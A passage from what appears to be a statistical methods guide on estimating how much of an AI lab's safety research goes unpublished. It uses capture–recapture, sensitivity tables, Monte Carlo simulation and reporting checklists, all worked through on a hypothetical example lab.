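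An odds ratio measures how closely the lists are linked. Of the nine results in the cards, four came out later and five did not, so their odds of coming out were 4 to 5. Of the results absent from the cards, six came out and an unknown number, h, did not, so their odds were 6 to h. Dividing the first odds by the second gives the odds ratio, and rearranging gives:

h = 7.5 × odds ratio

| Odds ratio | Results on neither list | All unpublished results | u |
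|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 19 | 24% |
| 1 (independent lists) | 7.5 | 22.5 | 27% |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 33% |
| 4 | 30 | 45 | 43% |
| 6 | 45 | 60 | 50% |

The true odds ratio at the example lab is 6. The lab's cards cited four of the ten projects that came out within a year, but only five of the other 50. The outsider can't calculate the ratio from the lists because 45 of those 50 projects are on neither list.

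Every row of the table fits the two lists equally well. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends setting limits on the odds ratio and reporting a range, and uses this approach to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels. An outsider who thought the odds ratio was between 1 and 4 would report 27 to 43 percent for the example lab. This range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure of 26 percent, but it still misses the true share of 50 percent because the true odds ratio is outside those limits.

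Sometimes a result appears on one list because it was on the other. A reporter might read about a result in a system card, ask the lab for details and publish them. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call this "precapture" in *Recapture or Precapture?* and compare it to setting aside some fish from the first catch and counting them again in the second. Such matches provide no information about the total, so if two of the four matches at the example lab arose this way, the outsider should remove them from the list of later disclosures. That leaves eight later disclosures, including two matches, and Chapman's formula gives (10 × 9/3) − 1 = 29 unpublished results, or 33 percent.

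A third list lets the outsider test for some links but doesn't solve the problem. Jones and colleagues compared lists of people with drug problems in England from treatment services, arrests and probation, which together contained 192,551 different people. Four models fitted the data perfectly, yet their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The standard rule for choosing a model selected the one with the highest estimate, which experts considered infeasible because it conflicted with surveys and drug-related deaths. Adding a list of prisoners raised the estimate to 1.6 million. Jones and colleagues advise choosing sources that are not closely linked and recording how each person came to be on each list. An outsider studying AI labs could likewise note whether a late report cites a system card.

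### Projects that can never surface

Capture–recapture also assumes that every project has some chance of appearing on each list. Suppose 35 of the example lab's 60 unpublished projects were so dull or unsuccessful that nobody would ever cite them in a card or write them up. The outsider could then use the two lists to estimate only the other 25, and the estimate of 21 is reasonably close to that. The estimate would be the same if there were more of these hidden projects, and so would the correction for late disclosures.

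These 35 hidden projects are also the main reason the lists seem linked. Among the 25 projects that can surface, ten are on neither list, so the odds ratio is only 1.3. Including the hidden projects raises it to 6.

Smaller differences in visibility cause a smaller error in the same direction. Fisheries scientists deal with this by making separate estimates for groups such as males and females, then adding them up. An outsider could do the same for tests of dangerous capabilities and exploratory research, but with only four matches, some groups would have no matches.

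### Matching results between lists

Matching errors can raise or lower the estimate. If the outsider misses that a card and a later paper describe the same study, the overlap falls from four to three. Chapman's formula then gives 26.5 unpublished results, and u rises from 26 to 31 percent. Wrongly matching two different studies raises the overlap to five and lowers u to 22 percent.

The second mistake is likely if the outsider matches by topic. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of AI incidents with company filings, counted an incident as covered if the filing disclosed the same type of risk. Requiring the text to match would have lowered the count. Two studies of deception should count as a match only if details such as the model, method and date agree.

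Listing items that don't belong also inflates the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where errors in reading an animal's DNA create "ghost" individuals that researchers never catch again. If two of the five results that appear only in the cards were routine tests, removing them would lower the estimate from 21 to 16.6 and u from 26 to 22 percent.

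Both lists must also cover the same work. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a study of hospital records in France, required its two sources to share a case definition, a period and a geographical area. A lab study finished in December could not have appeared in a card released that March, so the outsider should include cards released early the next year if they describe work from the year in question.

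### Varying all the inputs together

A simulation can show which values of u are plausible if several inputs are wrong at once. The outsider gives each input a best guess and a range, then has a computer pick random values thousands of times. This example uses the headcount formula with an allowance for time spent on research, u = 1 − P/(N × f × r):

| Input | Best guess | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
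| Published papers (P) | 60 | 55 to 66 |
| Safety headcount (N) | 200 | 100 to 400 |
| Share of staff time spent on research (f) | 0.7 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Papers per full-time researcher (r) | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.3 |

1. Draw a value for each input, treating half the best guess as equally likely as double.
2. Calculate the unpublished share, u.
3. Discard the draw if u is below the floor of 20 percent.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the remaining values.

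About 19 percent of the draws fall below the floor. The middle 90 percent of the rest run from 25 to 76 percent, with a median of 52 percent. This range has a probability attached, but that probability depends on the outsider's judgement about the inputs. Someone who estimated the headcount differently would get a different range from the same evidence.

The simulation above treats the inputs as independent, which is often wrong. A higher headcount usually includes more people who do little research, so N and f tend to move in opposite directions. With a correlation of −0.8 between them, the range narrows to 25–70 percent. Errors can also reinforce each other. For example, a wide definition of safety might raise both N and r by adding staff and short reports that they finish quickly. With a correlation of 0.8 between N and r, and the other inputs independent, the range is 25–81 percent.

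Some shared errors cancel out. Suppose the outsider uses the same search to count the lab's papers and to measure the output rate at other safety groups. If the search misses a tenth of the papers everywhere, P and r are both a tenth too low, and u doesn't change. The simulation should draw this error once and apply it to both inputs, because two separate draws would make the range too wide.

Treating shared errors as independent is riskier when several methods seem to agree. Averaging two estimates of u that each have a standard error of ten percentage points reduces the error to about seven points if their errors are independent, but not at all if the errors are identical. System cards and later disclosures both tend to miss failed research, and capture–recapture uses those same two lists, so agreement among the three methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

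The outsider shouldn't average the capture–recapture estimate with the headcount estimate, because capture–recapture covers only results that could surface, while the headcount method tries to cover everything. Capture–recapture is more useful as an alternative lower limit. Using its 26 percent instead of 20 percent in the third step raises the bottom of the simulated range from 25 to 30 percent, but the 26 percent is itself an estimate, and the true share could be lower.

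### Papers and results are unequal units

All these calculations count each unpublished result as one paper. We can also count findings, of which the example lab's papers contain 160. If each of the 15 known unpublished results is one finding, the unpublished share is at least 15/175, or 9 percent. If each is a project with three findings, the share is at least 45/205, or 22 percent.

Incident databases have the same difficulty. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and attacks involving AI agents, records a malware campaign once no matter how many victims it had, so the number of records can't show how many people were affected.

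The choice of unit can change an estimate even when researchers use capture–recapture carefully. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that records omit 19 to 38 percent of deaths but 28 to 47 percent of fatal incidents, presumably because incidents with few deaths are easier to miss. The example lab's unpublished share is likewise higher when measured in projects than in researcher hours.

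An outsider who knows little about the size of the unpublished results can make size another input to the simulation. The floor becomes wK/(P + wK), where K is the number of known unpublished results and w is their average size, measured in papers. If w is between one third and two, the example lab's floor is between 8 and 33 percent. It is better to report this range, because a single figure would hide the choice of w.

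### What to report

GATHER, a checklist of 18 items for reporting global health estimates, is a useful model for reporting estimates of this kind. An expert group convened by the World Health Organization published it in 2016. According to *Global estimates of country health indicators*, researchers who follow it should define what they are estimating, explain how they found their data, state what they excluded and say how others can get their code. Following the checklist gives readers the information they need to judge an estimate, but as *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage* points out, it doesn't make the estimate good.

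An estimate of a lab's unpublished share needs at least seven items:

| Item | Entry for the example lab |
|---|---|
| Definition | Research led by the lab's staff to make AI systems safer, including practical risks; routine tests excluded |
| Unit | Papers, with each unpublished result counted as one paper |
| Period | Work finished during the year |
| Cut-off date | 31 December of that year |
| Sources | Research pages, team blogs, a preprint server, conferences, staff lists, system cards and one year of later disclosures |
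| Assumptions | The four inputs and their ranges, independent errors, and a floor based on 15 known results |
| Range | 25 to 76 percent in the simulation; 20 to 81 percent across the scenarios |
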